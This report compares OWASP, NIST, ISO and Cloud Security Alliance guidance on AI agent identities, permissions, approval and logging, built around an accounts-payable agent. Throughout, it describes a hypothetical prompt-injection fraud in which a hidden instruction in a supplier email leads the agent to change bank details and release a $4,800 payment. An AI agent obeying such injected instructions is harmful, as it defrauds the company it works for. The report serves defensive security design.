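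An agent's permissions can easily go unreviewed, because the AI team may assume that the security team has reviewed them, while the security team treats the agent as an AI matter. Organizations can assign this responsibility under control A.3.2, whose guidance lists security and human oversight among the areas that may need defined roles.

### What other ISO work adds on agents

The vocabulary for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that can sense and respond to its surroundings and act towards its goals. The definition does not mention language models, tools or permissions, so it would fit a robot vacuum cleaner as well as `ap-agent`.

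Its definition of autonomy is much narrower than the usual one. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The accounts-payable agent is not autonomous under this definition, because it chooses its steps but the company sets its goal. ISO calls a system under outside constraint "heteronomous". A contract that promised "no autonomous systems" in ISO's sense could still allow an agent that releases payments on its own.

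A draft amendment on generative AI, as published by the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2025), adds terms such as "large language model" and "prompt" but does not change the definition of an agent. It defines "token" as a unit of content that a model processes, which is unrelated to an access token. A second amendment has been under way since October 2025, according to *Information technology* by the German standards institute DIN.

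ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability, or whether a person or another system can intervene in what an AI system is doing. It bears on an agent's permissions only indirectly. Being able to stop the accounts-payable agent halfway through a batch of payments is valuable, but it does not determine which payments the agent could make before anyone noticed. SC 42 is extending the specification with ISO/IEC 42105, which ISO/IEC describes as guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems.

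ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. SIST's overview of the draft amendment refers readers to it for prompt injection and jailbreaks, and listed it as a committee draft in 2025. It comes from SC 27, the joint subcommittee responsible for 27001. Its advice could help a company choose controls for an agent, but because it is guidance, it would not give an auditor new requirements to enforce.

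No title on ISO's list of SC 42 standards and projects mentions AI agents. The closest projects deal with logging, human oversight, incident reports, red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and human-machine teaming. One of the human-machine teaming projects would set requirements for organisations where people and AI systems work together, according to ISO. The list also includes ISO/IEC 42003, an early-stage project on how to implement 42001. It would be a suitable place to explain how the tooling and logging controls apply to an agent.

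The wider joint committee has not filled the gap either. JTC 1 (2026) reported groups on the metaverse and brain-inspired computing in the highlights of its May 2026 meeting, but none on agents. It also arranged a summer survey on future standards. In August, ISO (2026) listed a new proposal titled "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness". It comes from the blockchain committee, and its title does not specify that the agents are AI.

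### What an auditor could ask about the accounts-payable agent

With 42001 alone, an auditor could ask:

- Is the agent within the scope of the management system?
- Who is responsible for it, and do they know?
- Did the risk assessment consider that a supplier's email might contain instructions, and who accepted the remaining risk?
- How does the company know that the $5,000 approval rule works?
- What does the company log while the agent is running, and who reads the logs?

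A company with good records could answer most of these questions without opening the accounting system. The question about the risk assessment is the most probing. If the company never considered hostile email, a competent auditor should ask why, since the agent's whole job depends on email from outsiders.

With 27001 as well, the auditor could also ask:

- Who approved each of `ap-agent`'s access rights, and when did someone last review them?
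- Why does the mail key allow sending and deleting when the agent only reads?
- If the company retired the agent today, how would it revoke the access token and the mail key?
- Why can one identity both change a supplier's bank details and release a payment?

Someone has to look at the actual permissions to answer these questions. As with least privilege in NIST's catalogue, the mail key would probably fail and the `suppliers.edit` scope might pass, but here the reason is that the auditor checks rights against the company's own policy. The last question matters most for the fraud, and the answer depends on whether the auditor treats one program as holding two conflicting duties.

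An auditor working only with ISO 42001 could reach the same questions by taking the risk assessment far enough, but ISO 27001 has a control the auditor can cite for each one.

### The argument over certifying a process

A company can meet every requirement of ISO 42001 and still run an agent with dangerous permissions. The company sets the scope, the criteria for acceptable risk and most of the controls, and its own managers accept the remaining risk. The accounts-payable company could record that the agent might pay a fraudster up to $5,000 at a time, judge this tolerable and pass its audit. The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

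This is worse for agents because audits happen at intervals, while a developer can give an agent a new tool in a few minutes. The company should repeat its risk assessment after a significant change, but someone has to recognise that the new tool is significant.

Customers can also assume that a certificate covers more than an auditor has checked. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page from a company that sells customer-service software, says certification demonstrates that the company applies the standard's principles and controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". A customer could easily take that to cover the product's permissions, which the auditor may never have examined.

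*ISO/IEC 42001*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the standard's aim as helping businesses and society benefit from AI and reassuring people that organisations develop it responsibly. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in promoting the standard. The standard itself makes the more modest claim that an organisation that conforms can "generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

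The better defence of the standard is that it requires the company to monitor whether its controls are effective, verify that its risk treatment works and revise the treatment if it does not. If the company lost $4,800 to the supplier fraud, recorded the loss and left the agent's permissions unchanged, an auditor would have good grounds to find that it had breached the standard. A fixed list of safe permissions could not require the company to correct controls that fail, and it would suit some agents badly and soon be out of date. A management system also gives somebody the authority and budget to fix a problem that engineers may have known about for months.

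This defence is convincing for a company that already has an accurate picture of its agents. It is weaker for a first failure, because the company may not learn that a control doesn't work until an attacker gets past it. Testing the agent with hostile emails would reveal this earlier. If the company has selected control A.6.2.4, the standard requires it to define measures for verifying and validating its AI systems, but the company chooses the tests.

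ISO/IEC 42007, a draft on SC 42's list, is a framework for building assessment schemes for AI systems and might eventually support certificates for particular products. For now, a customer relying on a 42001 certificate should ask for its scope, the statement of applicability, the agent's current list of permissions and the results of recent attack tests. The certified company must make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so it may refuse some of these requests.

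## What does the Cloud Security Alliance recommend?

The CSA's AI Controls Matrix includes a control written specifically for the tools an agent may use, which ISO's standards and NIST's finished documents do not. The CSA has also published a plan for rebuilding identity systems around agents and a scheme in which agents earn autonomy in stages. These three recommendations differ a good deal in standing.

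### What counts as CSA guidance

Working groups produce the CSA's main guidance. The Security Controls Catalog Working Group is responsible for the matrix, and the Identity and Access Management Working Group writes papers on identity. Some papers first appear under the label "Open Peer Review", which means the CSA is still collecting comments.

The CSA's website also carries posts by named individuals. In *Beyond Human Identity*, Mukhija and Gupta (2026) observe that companies extended identity systems from employees to service accounts on the assumption that an identity makes no decisions of its own. This is a good observation, but it isn't CSA policy. Vendors commission some of the CSA's surveys. Strata Identity paid for one in which the CSA found that identity systems built around people cannot keep up with agents. The short research notes from CSA Labs are useful leads, but they should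 not be cited as the organisation's guidance.

### The case against existing protocols

The Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA) most detailed work on the subject is *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (August 2025). The CSA argues that adapting existing protocols is not enough, because they were designed for people and predictable programs.

Most of the criticism concerns OAuth. Its scopes cannot express a permission such as "all photos from last week". A plain OAuth token does not show whether a person or an agent is acting. It also stays valid for its full lifetime, usually an hour, even if an attacker takes over the agent in the first minute.

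Authority becomes harder to trace when agents create other agents. In one of the CSA's examples, a user asks a planning agent for financial advice, and the planner starts a second agent to work on taxes. If the tax agent opens another client's file, it is unclear whether the planner or the user is responsible.

SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is an older standard that lets a company's login server confirm an employee's identity to other applications. The CSA considers SAML messages too bulky for software that logs in constantly, and cites a benchmark by the identity company Okta in which AI workloads made 148 times as many authentication requests per hour as people. SAML also describes users through attributes set in advance, which carry little information about an agent's current task.

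The CSA accepts both SAML and OpenID Connect for logging people in to the platforms where they run agents. After logging in, an employee who connects an agent to a file store and a chat application approves each connection separately. These connections bypass the company's central login system, so its administrators may not know about them.

Several of these objections apply only to OAuth without its extensions for detailed permissions, protection against token theft, and delegation. Those extensions already existed when the CSA published its paper. Two other objections are harder to answer. Agents from unrelated companies have no login server that they all trust, and cancelling a token at the server does not end access at a service that has stored the earlier decision to allow it.

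### Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials

The CSA proposes basing an agent's identity on a decentralized identifier (DID), a name such as `did:example:agent123`. Anyone who looks up the name gets a document containing the agent's public keys and the addresses where other software can reach the agent. The agent proves that it controls the name by signing a message with its private key, and the recipient can check the signature against the public keys in the document. The registry used for the lookup can be a distributed ledger, a company's own database or an ordinary website.

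A DID establishes only which agent is acting. The CSA uses verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent, to establish what it may do.

1. An issuer, such as the company's finance department, signs a statement that the agent may read invoices.
2. The agent stores the credential and presents it with a request.
3. The recipient checks the issuer's signature, the validity dates and a list of revoked credentials.
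4. The recipient decides whether it trusts this issuer on this subject.

The fourth step is the hardest, because a signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true. The CSA suggests registries of accredited issuers, which someone would have to run and police.

Credentials can be as narrow as one in the CSA's paper that lasts 15 minutes and lets a temporary agent perform one action with one tool on a named input file. An agent can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it holds a suitable credential without revealing the rest of the credential's contents. A copy of an agent gets its own decentralized identifier (DID). When one agent creates another, the new agent carries a credential naming its parent.

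### The accounts-payable agent under this design

Suppose the company adopted the whole design and its agent had to pay $4,800 for invoice 1047.

1. **Registration.** The company gives the agent a DID and keeps the private key in protected storage. The finance department issues a credential that lists the agent's tools.
2. **Discovery.** The agent needs help reading a scanned invoice. It queries the Agent Name Service, a proposed directory modelled on the internet's domain name system, for an agent with that ability. The directory returns a signed record containing the scanner's DID.
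3. **Permission.** The company's workflow software issues a 15-minute credential for this one payment.
4. **Request.** The agent presents its credentials to the accounting system. Middleware in front of the system intercepts the request and gathers facts about the agent, the supplier and the circumstances.
5. **Decision.** A separate policy service compares those facts with the company's rules and allows or denies the payment.
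6. **Revocation.** If security staff later find that an attacker controls the agent, they notify a central "session authority". It marks the agent's sessions as terminated in a shared record, and the middleware in front of each system then blocks the agent.

In the supplier fraud, every identity and credential would be valid, so only the decision at step 5 could stop the payment. The CSA describes a similar case in which an agent with permission to update stock levels tries to set the whole inventory to zero. As with OWASP's per-action authorization, a policy service that considers the circumstances could refuse such a request if somebody had written a rule against it.

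Central revocation at step 6 would clearly help this company, which now has to cancel the agent's access token and mail key separately. But it covers only systems that have the middleware. If the mail service still accepted the old key directly, an attacker could keep reading the mail.

The CSA also proposes trust scores that change with an agent's behaviour. In its example, a payment agent starts searching the directory for unrelated services and trying to reach internal systems it does not need. Its score falls, and the payment gateway then requires proof of a recent human approval or accepts only small payments. This could expose an intruder exploring the network. The score would give no warning of the supplier fraud, because the agent behaves normally until it edits the bank details, moments before it pays.

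The design is more useful between companies, a case that NIST has postponed. The CSA describes a retailer's agent that signs each purchase order so the supplier's agent can verify it before acting on it. If suppliers signed changes of bank details in the same way, an attacker who controlled only a supplier's mailbox could not produce a valid request. But every supplier would need a signing key and would have to keep it outside the mailbox.

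Within one company, decentralization adds little. In its comparison, the CSA rates a centralized system as highly suitable for internal agents and a decentralized one as poorly suited. Public ledgers can be slow and expensive, and their entries are very hard to delete when privacy law requires it. The accounts-payable company would probably run a private registry, and its agent's DID would then serve much the same purpose as the name `ap-agent` in the login system today.

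### Prototypes, and the case for extending OAuth

Developers have built parts of the design. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) points to open-source demonstration kits for agent identities and access management, and to a demonstration video. It leaves large-scale benchmarking to future work, including tests of the shared session record, which might have to track millions of sessions. It proposes that adopters track nine performance measures, such as the time needed to revoke an agent's access everywhere. According to the CSA, standard security monitoring tools could not yet compare an agent's behaviour with its declared purpose.

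The same framework appeared in May 2025 as a research preprint, *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), so the two documents should not count as independent support for the idea.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, agrees in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that existing systems wrongly assume long-lived users, coarse roles and trust that lasts for a whole session. But it takes the opposite view of the remedy. Like NIST, it wants companies to extend their existing identity systems to treat agents as identities they can verify and audit, with controls comparable to those for people and service accounts.

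The CSA is less opposed to this than its main argument suggests. The same paper has a section on the urgent need to update OAuth, and its proposed framework includes OAuth extensions. One parameter the framework would use, `actor_token`, has been part of OAuth Token Exchange since 2020.

For the accounts-payable company, extending OAuth is the better choice. It already runs an OAuth login server, and a second identity system would add another place where it could overlook a credential. The case for DIDs is stronger where agents from many companies deal with each other and no company can act as the authority for the rest.

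### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls that extends its older catalogue for cloud computing, so a company can use it without replacing anything it already uses. The first version came out in July 2025, and its page (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025, *AI Controls Matrix v1*) now directs readers to version 1.1, from June 2026. Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 domains, up from 243 controls, and a questionnaire of 320 questions for assessing them (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The CSA's assurance programme, STAR for AI, is based on the matrix.

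No domain is devoted to agents. Of the 18 controls in the identity and access domain, only IAM-18 is about agents. The application security domain includes AIS-11, on security boundaries for agents, and AIS-13, on running AI tools and plugins in isolated environments.

The CSA gives each control a short requirement and much longer guidance, divided by role. The accounts-payable company would use the CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). Three of the identity controls matter most for its agent.

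IAM-18, Agent Access Restriction, requires the company to restrict an agent to the tools and plugins it needs for its work. Under the guidance, the company should keep an inventory of the agent's tools that records what each can do, how sensitive the data are and who owns the tool. The company would have to list the payment-release tool, which it could leave out under ISO's guidance on tooling. The requirement applies to whole tools, however, so the agent would keep the supplier-records tool, which it needs. The problem of bank details is addressed only in the guidance for vendors, which recommends that they let customers restrict a tool's individual capabilities.

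IAM-12, Unique Identities, requires the company to be able to trace activity to a unique ID. The CSA's guidance applies this to agents and suggests separate service accounts for different tools and model versions. With a separate account for each model version, if the vendor replaced the model inside `ap-agent`, the company could tell from the log which model had made a bad payment.

The requirement in IAM-04, Separation of Duties, doesn't mention agents, but its guidance tells AI customers to apply the principle to "any privileges given to AI agents". It also recommends giving authorization, approval and execution of critical functions to different identities. This is the most useful advice in the matrix for preventing the supplier fraud. Although the guidance isn't part of the requirement, it makes clear that the principle applies to software, which the similar NIST and ISO controls leave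 to the assessor to decide.

Other controls are much vaguer. The whole requirement of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents," so two companies could meet it with very different limits. The guidance adds that boundaries should depend on the agent's role and the sensitivity of the data, and that the company should test them with simulated attacks.

AIS-15 has a more serious problem. It requires mechanisms that let a model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. It suggests putting marker strings around each kind of text, or using labels and standard templates. As David C explained, such marking makes prompt injection harder but does not rule it out. The company could satisfy an assessor by wrapping every supplier email in markers and still lose $4,800 to an injected instruction.

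Control numbers have changed between versions of the matrix. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists an earlier version, in which IAM-12 was about protecting logs and the restriction on agents' tools was IAM-19. A contract that cites a number without a version could therefore refer to the wrong control.

Bregkou reports that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the CSA's 247 controls and lacks a counterpart for only five. But ISO's 38 controls are broad, so each must match several of the CSA's, and an ISO certificate is not evidence that a company meets the CSA's more detailed requirements. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile fully cover only 18 of the CSA's controls. Bregkou attributes this to their purpose, since NIST addresses infrastructure security in other documents, such as SP 800-53.

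### The Agentic Trust Framework

The matrix treats an agent's access as something to set and review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* presents five questions for a company to answer before an agent may act. They cover the agent's identity, its behaviour, the data it handles, the access it has and the response if something goes wrong. Under the framework, an agent starts with almost no freedom and gains more as it proves reliable.

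The four levels have the names of job grades. Gamut's *Agentic Trust Framework (ATF)*, a third-party summary, describes what each allows.

| Level | What the agent may do | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Observe and report, with read-only access and continuous oversight | List the invoices that seem ready to pay |
| Junior | Recommend actions, which a person must approve first | Draft payments for the clerk to release |
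| Senior | Act within set limits and notify people afterwards | Release small payments and send the clerk a list |
| Principal | Act alone in an approved area, under strategic oversight | Run accounts payable while managers review the results |

The agent now works at two levels. It releases payments up to $5,000 like a Senior and needs approval for larger ones like a Junior. The company would do better to assign levels to actions than to the agent. Changing bank details, for example, could stay at the Junior level permanently.

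According to Gamut, promotion requires a sufficient trust score and further checks. Another summary, AI Era's *CSA MAESTRO / CSA Agentic Trust Framework*, mentions five promotion gates. Since four levels allow only three promotions, the gates are presumably conditions an agent must meet rather than steps between levels.

Like the Berkeley profile's levels of autonomy, these give an assessor something to check, such as whether a "Junior" agent can act without approval. But a good record is weaker evidence for an agent than for an employee. The accounts-payable agent could process 10,000 honest invoices correctly and still obey the first email with a hidden instruction. The company should test the agent with hostile emails before promoting it, and repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model, because the agent earned its record with the old model.

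The trust framework dates from February 2026, according to AI Era. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released in June for open peer review, combines it with the CSA's own governance framework for people who own and run agents. The CSA promotes the trust framework and is still developing it, so it has less standing than the finished matrix.

### Work in progress at the CSA and its AI foundation

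The Identity and Access Management Working Group's 2026 report, "Defining Non-Human Identity", covers service accounts, devices and other software as well as autonomous agents, according to THE Journal's *Report Recommends Separate Governance Model for 'Non-Human Identities'* (2026). The group recommends that companies govern all of these separately from people, because software does not go through the business processes used to manage staff.

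The matrix's guidance for AI customers, for example, ties granting and removing users' access to personnel events such as hiring, transfers and departures. No such event occurs when the company stops using `ap-agent`, so somebody has to be responsible for noticing that the agent is no longer in use and removing its access.

In March 2026 the CSA launched a separate nonprofit, the CSAI Foundation, for its work on AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) explains that guidance alone is no longer enough and that the CSA wants to operate some of the systems on which trust in agents depends. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) reports that the foundation acquired two specifications for agents in April. One is Autonomous Action Runtime Management, which, judging by its title, concerns control over agents' actions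 while they run, as OWASP's Agent Control Standard does.

The foundation also plans to add an annex on catastrophic risks to STAR for AI. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), the foundation plans to develop validation methods until the end of 2026, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and then publish the first registry entries. The April announcement included no text for the annex's controls.

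## Where do the four agree, and where do they conflict?

The owner of the accounts-payable agent must make seven decisions before the agent handles real money. The table shows what each body recommends. OWASP's answers come mostly from its list for agents. Velida's *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* quotes that list's advice on identity point by point and checks a home-made agent against it. The other bodies' answers come from several documents of different standing, so the table names them. "Silent" means a standard does not address the question.

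| Decision | OWASP | NIST | ISO | CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the agent uses | Its own | Its own, tied to the person or system operating it (August post) | 42001: silent. 27001: the company manages all identities, including non-human ones | A unique ID (matrix); a separate decentralized identifier for each copy (identity paper) |
| How long credentials last | Short-lived, issued for each task | As short-lived as the agent; no figure (August post) | 42001: silent. 27001: no set lifetime, but the company reviews access rights | 15 minutes in one example (identity paper) |
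| What each tool may do | Only the operations the job needs | Only what the task needs (SP 800-53, AC-6) | 42001: silent. 27001: the company sets rules based on business and security needs | The agent gets only the tools it needs (matrix, IAM-18) |
| When a person must approve | Before high-privilege or irreversible actions | Sparingly (August post); approval by two people is optional (SP 800-53) | 42001: the company decides where it needs oversight | Depends on the agent's level (trust framework) |
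| How authority passes to a second agent | No inherited privileges without a new check of the original intent | Authority should shrink at each step (August post) | Silent | The new agent carries a credential naming its parent (identity paper) |
| What the company logs | Everything, with its origin | Each action, linked to the agent that took it (concept paper) | 42001: events while the system is in use, but not who acted | Activity, linked to a unique ID (matrix) |
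| How the company revokes access | Automatically, if the agent is idle or behaves abnormally | Someone can deactivate the system (AI RMF); SCIM could remove its accounts (concept paper) | 42001: silent. 27001: the company removes rights under its own policy | A central authority ends all the agent's sessions (identity paper) |

ISO 42001 alone leaves five of the seven questions unanswered. ISO 27001 helps with four of those, but leaves most of the details to each company.

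### The common ground

OWASP, NIST and the CSA all want each agent to have its own identity, with narrow, short-lived access, a link to a responsible person and a log of what it did. ISO's security standards give similar but more general guidance. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because Sotiropoulos lists both NIST and the CSA among those OWASP consulted on its list for agents, and least privilege is fifty years old. But it does show that a company is unlikely to regret adopting these measures, whichever framework its customers later ask about.

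Velida's agent, which answers questions about one person's activity, sleep, weight and food, shows the benefits and limits of a separate identity. It has its own identity in Microsoft Entra, a login system, and its database role covers a single database account. If it had shared the surrounding application's identity, an attacker who manipulated it might also have reached the application's stored secrets, logs and configuration.

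The requirement for short-lived credentials is harder to meet. Microsoft's cloud service automatically renews the tokens behind that identity, typically every 24 hours, but the agent's database role remains until somebody removes it. The role also doesn't distinguish between reading the chat history and deleting it. A company could therefore truthfully say that its agent uses short-lived credentials even though the agent's permissions last for years. The accounts-payable agent's renewable token has the same weakness.

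The four bodies also mean different people when they call for a link to a person. Delegation links a payment to the clerk the agent is acting for. NIST's AI RMF and ISO 42001 call for identifying who in the organisation is responsible for the system, which is probably a manager. Entra lets a company name a sponsor and an owner for each agent, as Velida did. But Velida's agent requests database tokens under its own identity, so the tokens don't identify a user. That does little harm in an application with one user. In a finance department, someone investigating a bad payment would see only the name `ap-agent` and would have to question perhaps twenty clerks to find out who was behind it.

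The four agree less on what to log. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the review board for OWASP's list for agents, OWASP recommends logs that nobody can alter afterwards. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could record both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way, but don't yet answer. After the supplier fraud, the most useful log entry would be the email that the agent read just before it changed the bank details. OWASP's advice to log the origin of everything would cover that email. ISO's guidance would not clearly require logging it, and a unique ID identifies only the agent.

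### Existing protocols or a new identity system

The clearest disagreement in the documents is between NIST and the CSA. NIST treats OAuth and related standards as the foundation for agents, while the CSA argues in its identity paper that adapting them is not enough. OWASP is closer to NIST. It advises companies to evaluate platforms that already manage agents as non-human identities, and its examples include Microsoft Entra and AWS Bedrock Agents. ISO does not choose between protocols.

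Most of this conflict comes from a difference in scope. The CSA's proposal makes most sense for external agents from untrusted sources, which NIST's project leaves out. For agents inside one company, the CSA rates a centralized system as highly suitable. Its AI Controls Matrix also requires a unique ID but doesn't require that ID to be decentralized, so the accounts-payable company can keep its OAuth server and still meet that control.

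Even within one company, it remains unsettled what exactly gets the identity. If the company runs three copies of the agent at the end of the month, all as `ap-agent`, and an attacker takes over one, security staff may have to stop all three. The CSA would give each copy its own identifier. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie them to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Separate identities don't require a new architecture. In Entra, one "blueprint" can govern many agent identities, and an administrator can disable an agent's identity without disabling the application around it.

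The CSA and NIST disagree on how to handle access between companies. The CSA proposes decentralized identifiers and signed credentials, while NIST has postponed the problem and so offers no answer yet for companies whose agents deal with unfamiliar parties.

### Limiting access and limiting autonomy

SP 800-53 and ISO 27001 limit what an agent can reach. OWASP's least agency and the CSA's levels also limit how much it may decide for itself. A company should usually apply both kinds of limit, because neither replaces the other. For example, an agent that may only read and report can still leak a confidential contract, and an agent permitted only to release payments can still release the wrong payment.

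OWASP and the CSA conflict over how much freedom an agent should have. The CSA's trust framework lets an agent earn more freedom by proving reliable, while OWASP's principle of least agency gives it only the freedom its task needs, however reliable it is. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has drafted payments for the clerk for a year without an error. Under the CSA's framework, that record would support a promotion that let the agent release small payments itself. Under least agency, the company would ask whether it needs an agent to release money at all, when the clerk could release the day's payments in ten minutes.

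The company can reconcile the two approaches by using the task to set the agent's maximum access and the agent's record to decide how much of that access to grant. OWASP's principle should take priority where money is involved, because a good record doesn't show that an agent can resist an attack.

### Approval as a safeguard and as a burden

OWASP advises companies to "require human approval for high-privilege or irreversible actions". NIST warns in its August post that frequent approval requests train people to approve without thinking. The two positions are compatible as long as few actions count as high-privilege or irreversible. If the company required approval only for payments above $5,000 and changes to bank details, the clerk and the finance manager might see a handful of requests a day.

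But bank payments are hard to reverse. If the company counts every payment as irreversible, an agent that handles 60 invoices a day will produce 60 requests, and NIST's warning applies in full. The CSA's Junior level has the same problem, because a person must approve everything the agent recommends. The guidance does conflict here, and the company has to decide which payments a person should review. One solution is for the clerk to approve a single daily list on which the accounting system has marked every new or recently changed account.

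The company also has to decide which actions trigger an approval request. Descope, an identity vendor, quotes OWASP's advice to require approval for "goal-changing actions". A hijacked agent can't be relied on to report that its goal has changed, so the trigger has to be something ordinary software can detect, such as an edit to a bank account number.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends putting the approval step inside the tool that performs the action. For example, in an application that writes social media posts, the tool that publishes a post would ask the user first. The model then cannot skip the approval. For payments, the accounting system is a better place for this step, because requiring approval there also stops someone who has stolen the token and calls the system directly.

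### Permissions set in advance or decided each time

ISO 27001 and SP 800-53 describe access as something an organisation grants, records and reviews. OWASP wants a policy engine to check every privileged step, and the CSA's identity paper puts a similar service in front of each system. The two approaches are compatible because a fixed rule can give different results as circumstances change. A manager can approve the rule "Do not pay an account whose details changed this week" in January, and the accounting system can apply it to each payment in June. AC-3 in SP 800-53 requires a system to enforce the organisation's policy, and does not prevent that policy from depending on circumstances.

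OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency calls for "complete mediation", which means checking every request against security policy. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed this principle alongside least privilege. Each check has to take more facts into account when the request comes from an agent.

Companies can easily claim to offer per-action authorization when they don't. Every tool call by Velida's agent passes through a gateway that checks its key or token, but Velida says the gateway doesn't check whether the call fits the user's question. It would stop an agent with an invalid key, but a similar gateway would not stop the fraud in the accounts-payable example. A buyer who reads "per-action authorization" in a product description should ask what the product checks besides identity.

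The CSA's trust scores are harder to reconcile with a traditional access review. If an agent's permissions depend on a score that changes hourly, a reviewer cannot tell from a list what the agent could do at a given time. In the CSA's example, an agent loses permissions when its score falls. A company that used scores only to remove permissions could still give the reviewer a fixed list of every permission the agent could have.

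### Technical controls and organisational process

The AI RMF and ISO 42001 cover who is responsible and how the company knows its controls work. OWASP, SP 800-53 and most of the CSA's matrix describe the controls. The bodies treat the two approaches as complementary. OWASP's *General controls*, part of its AI Exchange, lists ISO 42001 as a useful standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* tells developers to align their audit policies with ISO 27001 and 42001, and to draw on the AI RMF and OWASP's list for language-model applications.

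ISO 42001 and OWASP's advice can still lead to opposite decisions. ISO 42001 lets managers accept the risk of a fraudulent payment, while OWASP advises removing the agent's ability to change bank details, however much risk the company is willing to accept. A company that keeps the permission could pass its ISO audit while ignoring OWASP. A company could also follow OWASP but fall short of ISO 42001, for example if the engineer who applied OWASP's advice leaves and nobody notices when a colleague gives the agent a new tool.

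The documents differ in scope, so evidence that a company meets one does little to show that it meets the others. Companies often use published mappings to claim that meeting one shows they meet the others.

### The published mappings

A mapping, or crosswalk, lists the parts of one framework beside related parts of another. Companies use mappings to avoid collecting the same evidence twice. Two entries in the same row may require the same thing or only concern the same subject.

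NIST hosts a crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO 42001 and credits it to Microsoft on its *Crosswalk Documents* page. The crosswalk pairs each AI RMF subcategory with ISO clauses and controls but doesn't grade how well they match. It uses the final draft of ISO 42001 rather than the published standard, and it cites most controls by their numbers in Annex B, which contains guidance rather than requirements. It also has a few errors, such as a row that titles control B.3.2 "Management review inputs" when other rows correctly call it "AI roles and responsibilities". The crosswalk is useful as an index, but an auditor should not accept it as proof.

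NIST hosts a similar mapping between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing an AI system's impact. It links the AI RMF's section on accountability to the ISO sections titled "Allocating responsibilities" and "Approval process". The second presumably covers approving impact assessments, so its title could mislead someone looking for rules on approving an agent's actions.

The CSA's mapping of its matrix rates how complete each match is. Bregkou's figures imply that ISO 42001 only partly covers 97 of the matrix's 247 controls. For those 97, a company with an ISO certificate has to find out which part is missing.

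OWASP links its risks to the other bodies' frameworks in two documents. According to Cyber Security News, an appendix to OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications maps every risk to the AI RMF, NIST's generative AI profile and the CSA's matrix, among others. The much larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on September 1, connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using it to look for gaps in coverage.

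OWASP has also mapped its list for agents to AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI systems, in both directions. The mapping identifies eight gaps where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, particularly on agent identity and on containing agents while they run. This is more useful to a company than another list of matching numbers because it shows where meeting one document will not satisfy the other.

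### Following one permission through

The `suppliers.edit` permission made the supplier fraud possible by letting the agent change bank details. Under OWASP's Excessive Agency, the company should remove that ability from both the tool and the token, because the agent's job does not require it.

OWASP's appendix points to NIST's AI RMF, where the closest subcategory is Measure 2.7, which involves evaluating the system's security and documenting the results. A company could meet it with a report stating that the agent can change bank details and that a test email got it to do so. The NIST control that matches OWASP's advice is AC-6 in SP 800-53, but Cyber Security News does not list SP 800-53 among the documents the appendix refers to.

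The NIST-hosted crosswalk then links Measure 2.7 to seven parts of ISO 42001:

- data for developing and enhancing the system
- roles and responsibilities
- alignment with the organisation's other policies
- the process for assessing the system's impact
- objectives for responsible development
- documentation of design and development
- objectives for responsible use

None of these is an access control. The most helpful is alignment with other policies, because it could lead the company to its security policy and from there to the access controls in ISO 27001. But the crosswalk covers only ISO 42001, so the company has to make the connection to ISO 27001 on its own.

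Two links between the texts turn "remove this permission" first into "test the system and record the result" and then into "assign responsibilities and keep documents". Each link is reasonable, since all the texts concern security in some way, but a company could complete the whole chain without changing what the agent can do. The CSA's IAM-18 would not ensure that the permission is removed either, because it restricts only whole tools.

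Other rows vary in how closely they match. Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system in use, is linked to ISO's texts on monitoring and event logs, which match it closely. Manage 2.4 requires that somebody can deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. The linked ISO texts cover intended use, development processes, technical documentation and information for users, and a company could have all of these and still have nobody who can stop the agent at night. Map 3.5, on human oversight, is not linked to ISO's objectives for responsible use, which contain ISO's most useful advice on oversight.

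### Using the documents together

A company can best combine the documents by starting from one rule and using each document for the part it covers well. For the accounts-payable agent, the rule might be that software that reads outside email is not allowed to change bank details.

1. Engineers use OWASP's lists to work out how an email could lead to a payment.
2. The company records the risk under ISO 42001 or the AI RMF, and a named manager decides what to do about it.
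3. Engineers divide the work between two identities, citing separation of duties in SP 800-53, ISO 27001 or the CSA's matrix.
4. The authorization server issues each identity a token without the other's permissions, and the accounting system enforces the difference.
5. Testers send hostile emails, and the manager reviews the results.

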